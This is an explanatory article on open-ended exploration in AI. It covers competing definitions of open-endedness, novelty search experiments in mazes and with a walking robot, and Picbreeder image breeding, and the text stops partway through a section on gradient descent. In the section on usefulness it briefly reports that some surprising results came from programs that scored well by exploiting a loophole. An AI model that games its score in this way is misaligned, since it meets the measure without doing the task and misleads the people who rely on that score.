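# Open-ended exploration as a driver of progress in artificial intelligence: evidence and debate

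## What open-ended exploration is and what is claimed for it

Open-ended exploration is search that keeps finding new things and has no final answer to stop at. The idea comes from the study of evolution. Life on Earth has produced new kinds of organisms for billions of years, and researchers have long wanted a program that does something comparable. In artificial intelligence, the phrase now refers to a family of methods. Researchers define it in several competing ways and disagree about whether AI advances better when they give a program a target or let it explore more freely.

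### Search, objectives and evolution

In computing, search means trying out candidates from a set of possibilities, such as moves in a game, designs for an engine part, or settings of the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. An objective is a measure, fixed in advance, that the search is meant to increase. Researchers call it a fitness function in evolutionary methods and a reward when they train agents by trial and error.

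A machine with a single dial is enough to show the main difficulty. The dial has ten settings, and each has a score.

| Setting | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 9 | 7 |

A simple search program starts at setting 0, tries the neighbouring settings, and moves whenever the score goes up. It stops at setting 2 because 1 and 3 both score lower. Setting 2 is a local optimum, meaning that it scores higher than its neighbours, but it falls well short of the best setting, which is 8. To reach 8 in single steps, the program would have to pass through 3, 4, 5 and 6, which all score lower than 2. Exploration means trying candidates like these, which look no better or even worse, for what they may reveal or lead to. Exploitation means using the best candidate found so far. A search with limited time has to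 divide that time between the two.

An evolutionary algorithm does the same job with a population of settings, say 0, 2 and 5. It scores all three, discards the lowest (setting 5, with one point), copies the survivors with small random changes called mutations, and repeats. But setting 5 was nearest the summit. It was a stepping stone, an intermediate result that makes a later one reachable, and the algorithm dropped it because only the score counted. A rule that favoured settings unlike those already tried would have kept it.

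With ten settings, the program could try them all, or get off its small hill with a large random jump. Real problems have too many possibilities for that. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop past human level, treat learning as search through possible models. They note that brute-force search fails in virtually every domain beyond toy ones, however much computing power it gets. Success therefore depends on what guides the search.

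### From artificial life to machine learning

Researchers in artificial life, a field that builds lifelike systems in software, were the first to treat open-endedness as a programming problem. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, describe how they built worlds such as Tierra, Avida and Geb, filled them with competing digital creatures, and hoped for an explosion of complexity. In 1992 Mark Bedau proposed a set of "activity statistics" to measure whether one had occurred. Geb later met the test's strictest criterion, but observers could see its creatures learning to chase one another and little else, which started a dispute about what the test had measured.

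Novelty search, an algorithm by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, made the idea applicable to almost any problem, not just these miniature worlds. It selects candidates only for differing from earlier ones. Quality diversity methods followed, which look for the best solution of each of many kinds. Both approaches eventually stop finding anything new, because a maze, for example, has only so many places to go. Stanley and colleagues concluded that a fully open-ended system must produce new problems as well as new solutions. Their example is that there can be no giraffes without trees, which were a solution to the problem of survival and created an opportunity for an animal that eats from treetops.

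Machine learning researchers then built systems that generate their own training tasks. More recently, they have used foundation models, the large networks behind today's chatbots, to propose variations and judge which ones a person would find interesting.

### A definition with two inequalities

None of this settled what "open-ended" means. Later authors most often start from the definition in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024). A system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as designs, papers or game-playing programs, and an observer watches them arrive. After seeing the first t artifacts, the observer has a model for predicting a later one, number T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong that prediction is, and E[ ] means the average over chance. The system is open-ended for this observer if and only if two conditions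 hold.

*Novelty:* for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

*Learnability:* for every T, and every t and t′ with t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

In words, if the observer stops learning now, something harder to predict always lies further ahead; and if the observer keeps learning, each coming artifact gets easier to predict. Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a student who reads the papers of a research laboratory in order. With invented numbers, the student's prediction errors might look like this:

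| Papers read so far | Error on paper 4 | Error on paper 5 | Error on paper 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The laboratory's output is novel if the errors grow from left to right along each row, and learnable if they shrink from top to bottom down each column. If both patterns continue forever, the laboratory is open-ended for this student. The observer's choice of loss determines what counts as an error, so a student who cares about methods and ignores typefaces will not find a new typeface novel. The definition uses this choice to account for interestingness without mentioning it.

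Two imaginary televisions illustrate what the conditions rule out. They come from work on curious agents, where a program rewarded for being surprised may keep watching a source of random noise. The first television shows static. An observer can learn the statistics of static better and better, so the columns fall. But the hundredth frame is no harder to predict than the tenth, so the rows stay flat and the novelty condition fails. On the second television, somebody keeps switching to a channel chosen at random. Each switch can bring a surprise, but the observer can't use past channels to predict the next one, so the columns stay flat and the learnability condition fails.

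*TerraLingua* (2026) provides a less artificial case. It studies a simulated world in which agents driven by language models leave written artifacts for one another. Two variants of that world had higher rates of novelty than the standard one, but their artifacts scored lower for complexity (0.63 and 0.60, against 0.68), and the paper attributes the extra novelty to noise. It judges open-endedness by whether artifacts persist, build on one another and grow more complex. This second condition differs from learnability, but it addresses the same problem, which is that noise can also be novel.

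### Where the definition gives way

Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. A perfect Go player would never find a Go program novel, and a weak player would soon be unable to learn anything from it, so the program is open-ended only for players in between. Hughes and colleagues accept this, but reply that once the observer is specified, open-endedness can be tested by experiment. That seems right, though two people can still disagree about whether a system is open-ended while agreeing about everything it does.

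Time is a harder problem because nobody can watch a system forever, so Hughes and colleagues describe systems as open-ended up to some horizon. They give AdA, an agent that learned from a vast range of generated game tasks, a horizon of about a month of training. Taken literally, however, the novelty condition cannot hold over any finite run, because no artifact comes after the last one to be more surprising. The learnability condition is also strict, since a single misleading paper would break it, and they suggest a looser version that lets the loss rise with some small probability. Any measurement of a real system therefore tests an approximation to the definition.

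The third difficulty matters most for the argument about objectives. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo counts as open-ended for human experts, even though it was trained towards one fixed goal, winning. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from across machine learning, also uses AlphaGo to argue that reward-driven training can create knowledge that no human had. A system can therefore have an objective and still be open-ended in this sense, so showing that a system is open-ended does not show that objectives get in the way.

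### A definition built on useful information

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, raise a different objection, that an agent could keep producing novel, learnable strategies without getting better at anything. Their alternative definition is based on how much useful information an agent needs.

They work with bandits, the standard mathematical model of repeated choice. An agent picks an action, as a gambler picks a slot machine, receives a reward, and picks again, without knowing beforehand which actions pay. Let θ stand for the unknown facts about the payoffs. The *bit-equivalent* of a reward level ρ is the least information about θ that it takes to choose an action worth ρ on average:

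B(ρ) = the smallest I(θ; A) over all ways of choosing an action A with expected reward of at least ρ.

Here I(θ; A) is the mutual information between θ and A, which measures how much the choice of action reflects the facts. An environment is open-ended if some agent can earn rewards whose bit-equivalent, averaged over the first T rounds, grows in proportion to T.

A room with eight slot machines fails this test. Naming one machine out of eight takes three bits, so no reward there can require more than three bits of knowledge, however long the gambler stays. The environment that passes, which Zhu and Van Roy call "insatiable", resembles an endless row of switches. Each switch adds a fixed, unknown amount to the reward when it is on. The amounts average −1 with a standard deviation of 1, so about one switch in six helps, and turning switches on at random lowers the reward on average. An agent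 that only considers the first hundred switches can use at most a hundred bits, but one that keeps considering more switches, at a suitable pace, achieves the required growth.

Under this definition, open-endedness is judged by a reward instead of an observer, so it includes improvement and exists only relative to an objective. This is nearly the opposite of how artificial-life researchers used the word. The definition can't be used to score a process with no stated reward. So far it covers only bandit problems, in which actions don't change the environment, and the successful agent needs its designer to supply the schedule for widening the search.

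Momennejad and Raileanu (2026), in *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, offer another definition, based on the unbounded range of solutions a system can compose from a small set of reusable parts. They criticize systems in the stepping-stone tradition for tending to replay whole skills and seldom taking them apart. Because there are so many definitions, calling a system open-ended conveys little unless the definition is specified.

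### The argument that superhuman AI must be open-ended

Hughes and colleagues wanted a definition in order to support a thesis. Set out in steps, their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. An artificial superhuman intelligence, by definition, performs a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match.
2. That takes knowledge people do not have, so the system must keep producing things that are novel to people.
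3. People must be able to learn from what it produces, or they can neither use it nor oversee it.
4. A model that learns from a fixed body of data is not open-ended for an observer who can model that data, because at some point nothing new remains.
5. Nobody is likely to be able to collect in advance, efficiently, a dataset from which a model would acquire the ability to keep making discoveries. **(The weakest premise.)**

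They conclude that the fastest path to superhuman AI is to combine foundation models with open-ended algorithms that gather their own evidence, much as scientists do. They also predict that scaling up models on passively collected data would soon plateau.

The second step doesn't fully justify the move from "beyond people" to "endlessly beyond people", since a system could surpass everyone at everything and then level off. The third step is about what people should want. Hughes and colleagues themselves say that a system whose products became too complex for people to understand would no longer be open-ended for those people, but such a system might still be superhuman. The first three steps support the claim that a superhuman AI *worth having* would be open-ended, which is weaker than the thesis in their title. The fourth step follows from the case of the television showing static, with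 two exceptions that Hughes and colleagues grant: developers retrain models on new data, and a model can recombine ideas in its working context if something outside it checks the results.

The fifth premise matters most in practice and has the least support. Hughes and colleagues argue that societies seldom record how ideas develop, so the written record holds too few examples of discovery in progress. That is plausible, but how much a model can learn from the record is an empirical question, and they offer no measurement. The premise also concerns training on collected data, which is a shrinking part of how developers train models. By 2026, according to Genewein and colleagues, the later stages of training, which often use synthetic tasks and rewards, had begun to match or exceed the initial training on collected data in computing power used. This fits the view that models need experience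 of their own, but it doesn't settle whether that experience has to be open-ended or whether well-chosen rewards are enough.

Theory offers some support for the second possibility. AIXI is an idealised mathematical agent that no computer can run. It maximises the reward its environment supplies, and no other agent earns more on average across all computable environments when simpler ones get more weight. It explores only as far as exploring helps it gain reward, and stops once it is certain enough. In principle, then, a fixed objective does not limit intelligence. In practice, Genewein and colleagues point out, brute-force approximations to AIXI need computing power that grows impossibly fast. They leave open whether scaling up open-ended search and self-improvement would be enough to get from human-level to superhuman AI.

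### Four claims

People who favour open-ended exploration tend to treat four separate claims as one. Each claim needs different evidence, and one can be true while another is false.

The *claim about methods* is that, on hard problems, searching for novelty or diversity finds solutions that searching for the objective misses. Ordinary experiments can test this by running both searches on the same problem with the same budget, including a simpler method as a baseline, and repeating the run without the novelty component to measure its contribution. If a search for the objective with some routine exploration did just as well, that would count against the claim. Designers can also reintroduce part of the objective through their choice of novelty measure, for example by using a robot's final position to measure novelty when the task is to reach a position.

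The *claim about requirements* is that AI cannot go far beyond human ability unless it is itself an open-ended system. Stanley and colleagues cautiously suggested in 2017 that open-endedness "could be a prerequisite to AI", and Hughes and colleagues later stated the claim as a thesis. Successful open-ended systems cannot prove it, because another route might exist, but a single broadly superhuman system that failed the definition would refute it. The claim also risks becoming true by definition. If everything that keeps surprising people in a learnable way is open-ended, a superhuman system that people can follow will qualify however it was trained. The claim is testable only if it specifies the observer, the time span, and some feature of the system's workings that other systems lack. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, note that Hughes and colleagues describe a system's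 output but don't specify what inside the system produces it. Cao and Yang propose that it is the ability to invent new concepts, together with new standards for judging which concepts to keep.

The *claim about research* is that the field of AI itself advances through stepping stones that nobody planned. Cao and Yang describe science in these terms, with many researchers following directions that do not serve current aims and the community finding out later which were useful. The evidence for this claim is historical and requires tracing what a breakthrough depended on and what the people behind each part were trying to do at the time. A list of lucky discoveries is not enough, because it omits the exploratory projects that led nowhere and the planned ones that achieved their goals.

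The last is the *claim about usefulness*, that the unexpected solutions such search finds have practical value. Stanley and colleagues hoped for endless new designs for buildings, cars and medicines. Good evidence would be a design in use that beats the one it replaced, at a known cost, and that has passed some check other than the score the search was raising. Surprise alone is a poor guide to usefulness, since the 26 accounts that Dharna and colleagues collected include programs that scored well by exploiting a loophole as well as new strategies and scientific findings. Such a collection shows that both happen but not how often, because nobody submits the runs in which nothing surprising occurred.

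## Novelty search in mazes and walking robots

Novelty search is an unusually clean test of the claim about methods, because its inventors changed only the score that an existing evolutionary algorithm used to choose parents. Lehman and Stanley (2008) described the idea in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* and tried it on a simulated robot in a maze. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) added a two-legged walking robot and a long series of controls.

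### The deception argument

Deception occurs when improving on an objective's measure of progress leads away from the solution. Lehman and Stanley's everyday example is the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips harder the more its wearer pulls. The wearer escapes by pushing their fingers further in, which any obvious measure of progress would count as a step back.

Set out in premises, their argument goes roughly like this.

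1. An objective rewards candidates for closeness to the goal, as the objective measures it, and the search discards candidates that score badly.
2. The stepping stones to an ambitious goal often do not resemble the goal, so they score badly.
3. Nobody can list these stepping stones in advance. Engineers who do know them can reward each in turn, as when they hang a simulated walker from a string so that it can practise swinging its legs before it has to balance.
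4. A candidate that behaves unlike all earlier ones may be a stepping stone, so a search that rewards every such candidate will keep some that an objective would discard.
5. In many tasks the possible behaviours are few enough for a search of this kind to work through them.

It follows that a search that ignores an ambitious goal can sometimes reach it when a search for the goal cannot.

The argument for novelty search relies heavily on the premise that stepping stones do not resemble the goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, support this premise with examples. Humans look little like their flatworm ancestors, and on Picbreeder, a website for breeding pictures that helped to inspire the method, the ancestor of a recognisable picture seldom looked like it. But these examples were picked after the fact, so they don't show how often stepping stones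 look nothing like the goal. Sometimes the two are similar, since a better engine is frequently just a small change to a good one.

Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm that follows the objective won't solve it in a reasonable time. Under this definition, the claim that ambitious objectives are deceptive means little more than that they are hard to achieve. Lehman and Stanley need to show that the search fails because the objective misleads it, not because the networks are too simple or the runs too short. An experiment can test this by changing only the score and seeing whether the search still fails.

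### How the algorithm works

Novelty search needs a behaviour description, a few numbers used to tell whether two behaviours differ. In the maze, Lehman and Stanley used only the robot's position when time ran out, not the route it took. They modified NEAT, an algorithm that evolves the neural networks steering the robot, starting with small networks and adding nodes and connections over time. With novelty as the score, the algorithm runs as follows:

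1. Create a population of small networks (250 in the maze experiments).
2. Let each network steer the robot for 400 time steps, and record where the robot stops.
3. Score each stopping place by its distance from the places where other robots stopped, both those in the current population and those in the archive.
4. Add the behaviour to the archive if its score exceeds a threshold. The program raises the threshold when the archive is filling quickly and lowers it when nothing has entered for a while.
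5. End the run if a robot has reached the goal.
6. Otherwise, choose the highest-scoring networks as parents, make altered copies of them, and test those.

The score is called sparseness, and for a behaviour x it is

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

where μ₁ is the nearest other behaviour to x, μ₂ the second nearest, and so on up to the k-th. It is just the average distance to the k nearest neighbours. Lehman and Stanley set k to 15, but two neighbours are enough for an invented example. Suppose that the goal is at (5, 9) and that earlier robots stopped at (5, 6), (5, 5), (4, 6) and (2, 2). All but the last of these places lie in a dead end just short of the goal. Then come three new robots:

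| New robot | Stops at | Distance to the goal | Distances to the two nearest earlier stops | Novelty ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 5) | 4.1 | 1.0 and 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | (9, 2) | 8.1 | 5.0 and 5.7 | 5.3 |
| C | (5, 9) | 0 | 3.0 and 3.2 | 3.1 |

If A and B were the only choices, a search for the objective would breed from A, which is twice as close to the goal, and so send more robots into the dead end. Novelty search would breed from B. Robot C scores lower than B even though it is on the goal, because the formula doesn't include the goal. Only the separate check in step 5 detects that C has succeeded. B's advantage is also temporary, because once a few more robots have stopped near (9, 2), stopping there scores close to zero.

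### Many controllers, few behaviours

Lehman and Stanley argue that a search can ignore the goal without having to try everything, which would take too long, because it searches among behaviours, which are far fewer than networks. NEAT can always add another connection, so the number of possible networks is unlimited, but a robot's behaviour is defined only by where it stops in the maze. Thousands of different networks may drive the robot into the same corner, and these all count as one behaviour. After the first few, reaching that corner earns very little reward. The walls therefore limit the search in a way that the objective would otherwise have to. Lehman and Stanley add that NEAT orders the search by starting with small networks, and that simple behaviours tend to appear before complicated ones.

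Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011) qualified this reply in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*. Treating two controllers as the same is harmless only if they have similar prospects, meaning that their descendants are about equally likely to reach any given level of fitness. Kistemaker and Whiteson tested this on a 100-by-100 grid, where the search had to get from one corner to the opposite one. Cells that mirror each other across the diagonal joining start and goal have the same prospects. When they counted each mirrored pair as one behaviour, the average number of trials needed to find the goal fell from 63,440 to 27,427. They then paired cells across the other diagonal, which gives exactly as many behaviours but treats the start and the goal as the same. Only 6 of 70 runs succeeded, so having fewer behaviours doesn't help if the description hides differences in prospects.

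### The maze experiments

The simulated robot had six sensors for nearby walls and four that showed the rough direction of the goal. Lehman and Stanley drew two mazes, both with dead ends leading towards the goal. In the hard one, a robot first had to go a long way in what looks like the wrong direction. They compared novelty search with a search that rewarded closeness to the goal and with a control that chose parents at random. Each run could use up to 250,000 evaluations, each a trial of one robot. They later removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so that robots could wander off into empty space. The table gives the number of runs that reached the goal.

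| Maze | Novelty search | Search for the objective | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not reported |

Novelty search and objective-based search both always succeeded on the medium maze, but novelty search took 18,274 evaluations on average, compared with 56,334 for objective-based search. On the hard maze, novelty search took 35,109 evaluations when it succeeded.

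In the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal did no better than choosing parents at random, so the objective gave no useful guidance. A weak algorithm can't explain the failure, because the same networks, mutations and budget solved the maze almost every time when selection rewarded novelty instead. The objective-based search also included some exploration, since NEAT makes similar networks compete mainly with one another, which protects unusual ones, but this didn't prevent the failure.

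One could object that Lehman and Stanley drew the hard maze to be deceptive. They partly answered this by testing the methods on 360 randomly generated mazes, using small evolved programs instead of neural networks as controllers. Each method had ten runs on each maze. Novelty search solved significantly more mazes than either objective-based search or random selection, and made better use of extra time. But all three methods did worse as the shortest route to the goal got longer, and hardly any maze with a route of more than 80 squares was reliably solved by any method. The deception argument is about ambitious goals, and novelty search also failed on the most ambitious goals here. Lehman and Stanley conclude that, beyond some level of difficulty, aiming at one specific result from a random start may be futile whatever the method.

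### A walking robot

Mazes might simply suit novelty search, so Lehman and Stanley also tried it on a task that engineers already considered hard. A two-legged robot in a physics simulation had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could, and the trial ended if it fell. Its only sensors detected whether each foot was touching the ground. The objective was distance travelled, which an early robot can increase by toppling as far forward as possible, but this doesn't lead to walking. Novelty search instead described each robot's behaviour by the position of its centre of mass, recorded once a second.

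In 50 runs of each method, novelty search produced walkers that covered 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for the search that rewarded distance. The best walker from novelty search covered 13.7 metres, and the best from the distance-based search covered 6.8 metres. Repeated stepping appeared in 80% of the novelty search runs. More than 40% of the distance-based runs ended with a robot that took fewer than four steps.

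The walking result is weaker evidence than the maze result. The novelty score used the robot's position throughout the trial, while the objective used only the distance at the end. Lehman and Stanley reply that no one could add the intermediate positions to the objective without favouring some style of walking, which is fair, but novelty search still had more information to work with. They report no random-selection control for this task. They also left out the aids that most builders of simulated walkers use, such as enforced symmetry or a built-in rhythm, so the result shows that novelty search beat a plain objective, not that it beat the best available method for making a robot walk.

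### Large behaviour spaces

The maze with missing walls exposed the main weakness of novelty search. In open space, a robot can count as novel by heading off at a slightly different angle from the last one, so the search produces controllers that never have to deal with walls. *Abandoning Objectives* presents the result as confirmation that novelty search needs a task whose constraints limit the possible behaviours. Other researchers met the same problem. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) reports that the method gets lost in unrestricted domains, and proposes letting a person help steer it. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) warns that describing behaviour in too much detail has a similar effect, because it opens up regions irrelevant to the task.

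One of Lehman and Stanley's own experiments appears to contradict this. They recorded the robot's position 200 times per trial, so the description had 400 numbers instead of two, and novelty search solved the hard maze about as fast as before. They attributed this to the fact that NEAT tries simple networks first. Kistemaker and Whiteson gave another explanation, which looks better supported. In the hard maze, a robot's earlier positions are strongly correlated with its final one, so the additional numbers add little new information. In the medium maze the correlation is weaker, and a longer description did slow the search. When they added numbers that were independent of the goal, on their artificial grid, performance fell sharply. With one relevant point and three irrelevant ones in the description, 29 of 70 runs failed even after two million evaluations.

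A theoretical result helps explain both the successes and the failures. Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019), in *Novelty Search: a Theoretical Perspective*, argue that in the long run novelty search behaves like uniform random sampling of the behaviour space, as if the program picked the robot's stopping places at random. No program can do this directly, because it can only alter networks, and most random alterations leave the robot in the same few places. Novelty search evens out that distribution, which was enough in the hard maze.

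This account also implies a limit on what novelty search can find. If stopping places near the goal make up 1% of all possible ones, uniform sampling hits one about once in a hundred trials. Adding a field nine times the maze's size around it lowers the rate to about once in a thousand. Each irrelevant number in the behaviour description multiplies the space again. On this account, novelty search finds a goal because the goal takes up a sizeable share of the possible behaviours, which ambitious goals presumably don't.

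Novelty search may do more than sample the behaviour space uniformly. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020) suggest that it also keeps favouring parents whose offspring behave in many different ways, even after the search has reached the edges of that space. This would make later discoveries easier, which uniform sampling alone does not do.

Researchers also disagree about what the archive does. The usual explanation is that it stops the search from returning to areas it has already explored. In *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*, Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022) argue instead that the archive can make backtracking possible, that backtracking is often desirable, and that a key effect of the archive is to correct biases in where the search goes, including those caused by a poor behaviour description.

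### Whether the behaviour description brings the goal back

In the maze, the task and the behaviour description both concern the robot's final position, and Lehman and Stanley knew the task when they chose the description. A critic can therefore argue that they kept the objective but moved it into their definition of novelty.

Kistemaker and Whiteson take this criticism furthest. They argue that a good description of behaviour groups controllers by their prospects of producing fit descendants, so choosing one requires knowledge about fitness, which novelty search is supposed to ignore. They think that finding a good description may be as hard as solving the original problem. *Agent Spaces* (2021) makes a similar complaint, that the exploration, the diversity and the final reward all depend on what the practitioner believes. One of Lehman and Stanley's control experiments shows how much the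 description matters. When they described behaviour by distance to the goal, so that two robots on opposite sides of the goal could count as identical, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs instead of 39. It still did better than rewarding closeness to the goal, but it lost most of its advantage.

The best reply, also from Kistemaker and Whiteson, is that the designer has to know *which* features of behaviour matter, but not *how* they matter. It is obvious that position matters in a maze, but to reward the right steps one by one, a designer would already have to know the route that the search is meant to find. The description of behaviour can also be crude. Lehman and Stanley divided the hard maze into squares and treated all positions within a square as the same. Their worst case, a grid with only 16 squares, took 117,107 evaluations on average. This was about three times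 the usual number, but still far better than the search for the objective.

This reply seems to answer one form of the charge but not another. It shows that the maze comparison was fair, since both scores used only the robot's final position, and knowing that position matters was not enough for the objective-based search to succeed. It doesn't show that the method can work without knowledge of the task. Somebody still has to decide which differences in behavior matter, and that may be the hard part of a problem nobody understands. Researchers have tried to automate this decision. Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2015), in *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms*, mention descriptions computed automatically from a robot's sensors and motors, and *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (2021) has the program learn the behavior space.

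A related objection is that novelty is itself an objective. Lehman and Stanley answer that an objective describes where a search should go, while novelty favours no particular place and changes as the search proceeds. Strictly speaking, the critics are right, because the sparseness formula is fixed in advance and the search selects for higher values of it. But calling novelty an objective doesn't affect whether rewarding closeness to the goal helps or hurts, which is what the argument was about.

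### Mixing novelty with an objective

Pure novelty search is limited in practice because it doesn't improve the solutions it finds. A robot that barely reaches the goal gets the same novelty score as one that gets there efficiently, because both stop in the same place. *Sparse Reward Exploration via Novelty Search and Emitters* (2021) describes this as an inability to exploit rewards found during the search. Lehman and Stanley recognized the problem in 2008 and suggested using novelty search to find rough solutions and an objective to refine them.

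Gomes and colleagues tested several ways of combining novelty with closeness to the goal, on six mazes with 30 runs per method on each. The mazes ranged from one where about 30% of the space was irrelevant to the goal to an unbounded one where 99.5% was. Two mixtures did best. One added the novelty and closeness scores with equal weight. The other used a standard multi-objective algorithm, which treats novelty and closeness as separate aims and looks for good trade-offs between them. Both mixtures succeeded in significantly more runs than either pure novelty search or pure search for the objective. The multi-objective version explored the mazes nearly as evenly as novelty search did.

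The results depend on how novelty and fitness are combined. With 75% of the weight on novelty, the sum was hardly better than novelty alone. A third approach used novelty scores but gave zero to every robot in the less fit half of the population. It did worse than pure novelty search in the highly deceptive mazes, presumably because it excluded robots that were stepping stones to a solution. Lehman and Stanley also cite a replication by Jean-Baptiste Mouret in which novelty alone solved the maze fastest but mixtures produced more exact solutions.

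Most later methods combine optimisation with a search for variety. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2026) describe adaptation in nature as driven by two processes, optimisation and the open-ended production of variety, and cite quality diversity methods such as MAP-Elites as algorithms that run both at once. Their argument is conceptual, and they report no experiments.

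Scores that combine novelty with distance to the goal provide the best evidence on the claim about methods. Adding distance back into the score improved results on these six mazes, several of them deceptive by design, so distance still provides some useful guidance. The evidence supports a modest version of the claim: on small simulated tasks with a sensible behaviour description, rewarding novelty finds solutions that rewarding progress alone misses. The stronger advice in *Abandoning Objectives*, that to achieve the highest goals "you must be willing to abandon them", goes further than the maze results can support.

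## Picbreeder and images bred without a target

Novelty search requires someone to decide beforehand which differences in behaviour count. On Picbreeder, a website that Stanley and his students opened in 2007, visitors made that decision themselves as they bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. Stanley and Lehman's best-known story about objectives also comes from the site, and they later built a general argument about science on it.

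### How the site worked

*Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) describes a process much like breeding animals. A visitor saw 15 pictures and picked one or more as parents. The program made randomly altered copies, mixing the parents if there were several, and showed the visitor 15 new pictures. After some rounds, the visitor could publish a favourite. Anybody else could then "branch" it by breeding from a copy while the original stayed on the site.

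People tire of breeding images after 10 to 20 generations. Branching solved this problem by letting users continue from pictures that others had published. The average published picture had about 151 generations behind it, of which its last breeder contributed about 20.

The site stored each picture as a small neural network called a compositional pattern-producing network. The network takes the coordinates x and y of a point, plus its distance from the centre, and returns the colour of that point. Running it on every point draws the picture. Each node applies a simple function, and the choice of function strongly affects the picture. For instance, a node that computes 2e^(−x²) − 1 gives 0.56 at x = 0.5 and x = −0.5, so anything that depends on x only through this node is symmetric left to right. A sine gives repeating stripes. NEAT, the algorithm from the maze experiments, evolved the networks.

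This encoding partly explains why the pictures look orderly, since random networks of this kind draw tidy patterns, while random pixels look like static. But Secretan and colleagues found that networks bred by random choice didn't draw anything recognisable. By August 2010 visitors had published over 7,500 pictures, and many of them did resemble familiar things, such as faces, fish or landscapes.

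One of them was a car. Stanley wanted more alien faces, so he had branched one that another user had bred. By chance the round eyes moved lower and began to look like wheels, so he kept going and ended up with a sports car. "None of this theory would exist if I hadn't bred that car," he told the University of Central Florida (2015). It bothered him that he hadn't been trying to breed one. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) traces the published ancestors of a car from the site and finds a face, an eye and a frog.

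### Breeding the same pictures on purpose

The story doesn't show that somebody who wanted a car would have failed to get one. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested this by using six pictures from the site as targets. They kept the same algorithm and kind of network but replaced the human visitor with a formula that scored each candidate by its point-by-point similarity to the target. Each target got 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations, with 150 pictures per generation.

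| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Original network (functions, connections) | Successful runs | Average generations when successful | Network found (functions, connections) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 6, 5 | 14 of 20 | 3,774 | 19.5, 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 7, 7 | 11 of 20 | 3,500 | 20.3, 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 10, 16 | 1 of 20 | 4,840 | 18, 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 9, 12 | 0 of 20 | – | – |
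| Butterfly | 90 | 25, 75 | 0 of 20 | – | – |
| Skull | 74 | 23, 57 | 0 of 20 | – | – |

A run that failed to find the Skull went through 4.5 million pictures, while the line of breeding that led to the original took 74 generations of 15 pictures, or 1,110. All the users together had gone through about 2.1 million pictures to produce everything on the site, less than half as many as that one failed run.

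Woolley and Stanley blame the objective, because the early ancestors of the Eye look nothing like an eye and selecting for similarity discards them. They answer the complaint that their formula was crude by arguing that a better one would do even worse, since it would give those ancestors even lower scores. They also argue that the algorithm is not at fault, because it had already found all six pictures once.

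That reply works for the Eye but not for the Simple target. The Simple picture came from the first generation, so it had no ancestors to throw away, yet six of the 20 runs failed to reproduce it. When Woolley and Stanley supplied the right wiring and left only the connection strengths to find, 19 of 20 runs succeeded, so the difficulty seems to lie in finding one particular network structure. Picbreeder's visitors never had to do that, because they were looking for any picture they liked rather than a specified one. The experiment therefore changed both the task and the selection rule, and it can't separate their effects.

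Woolley and Stanley partly answer this. They say that deliberately breeding the Skull from scratch is virtually impossible, so human foresight can't explain the original discovery. This seems right, although one would also expect it if the trouble is aiming at a single picture. They also answer by changing what counts as a result. They say Picbreeder's achievement is that it keeps producing interesting pictures, and that evolution never produced the same organism twice either.

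They also argue that objectives damage the networks even when the search succeeds, because the successful runs on the two easiest targets ended with two to four times as much structure as the originals. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the set-up seems to have pushed networks towards a certain size regardless of the target. Woolley and Stanley print the final networks from ten runs per target, and these all have between 12 and 27 functions and between 15 and 34 connections. That is far too big for the Simple picture, but for the Skull it is only about half as many connections as the original had.

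In later work, Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019) used a quality diversity method to try to match pictures from the site, and it far outperformed a search for the objective alone. This suggests that the target itself was not the obstacle, and it agrees with the maze results, where mixtures of novelty and closeness to the goal did best. Picbreeder therefore supports the same modest form of the claim about methods, that searching for similarity alone is a bad way to match these pictures and that keeping a variety of candidates helps.

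### Same picture, different network

Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, adjusts all the connection strengths at once in whatever direction reduces the error. It can copy a Picbreeder skull almost perfectly. In their position paper *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley (2025) accept this and base their argument on what is inside the network instead.

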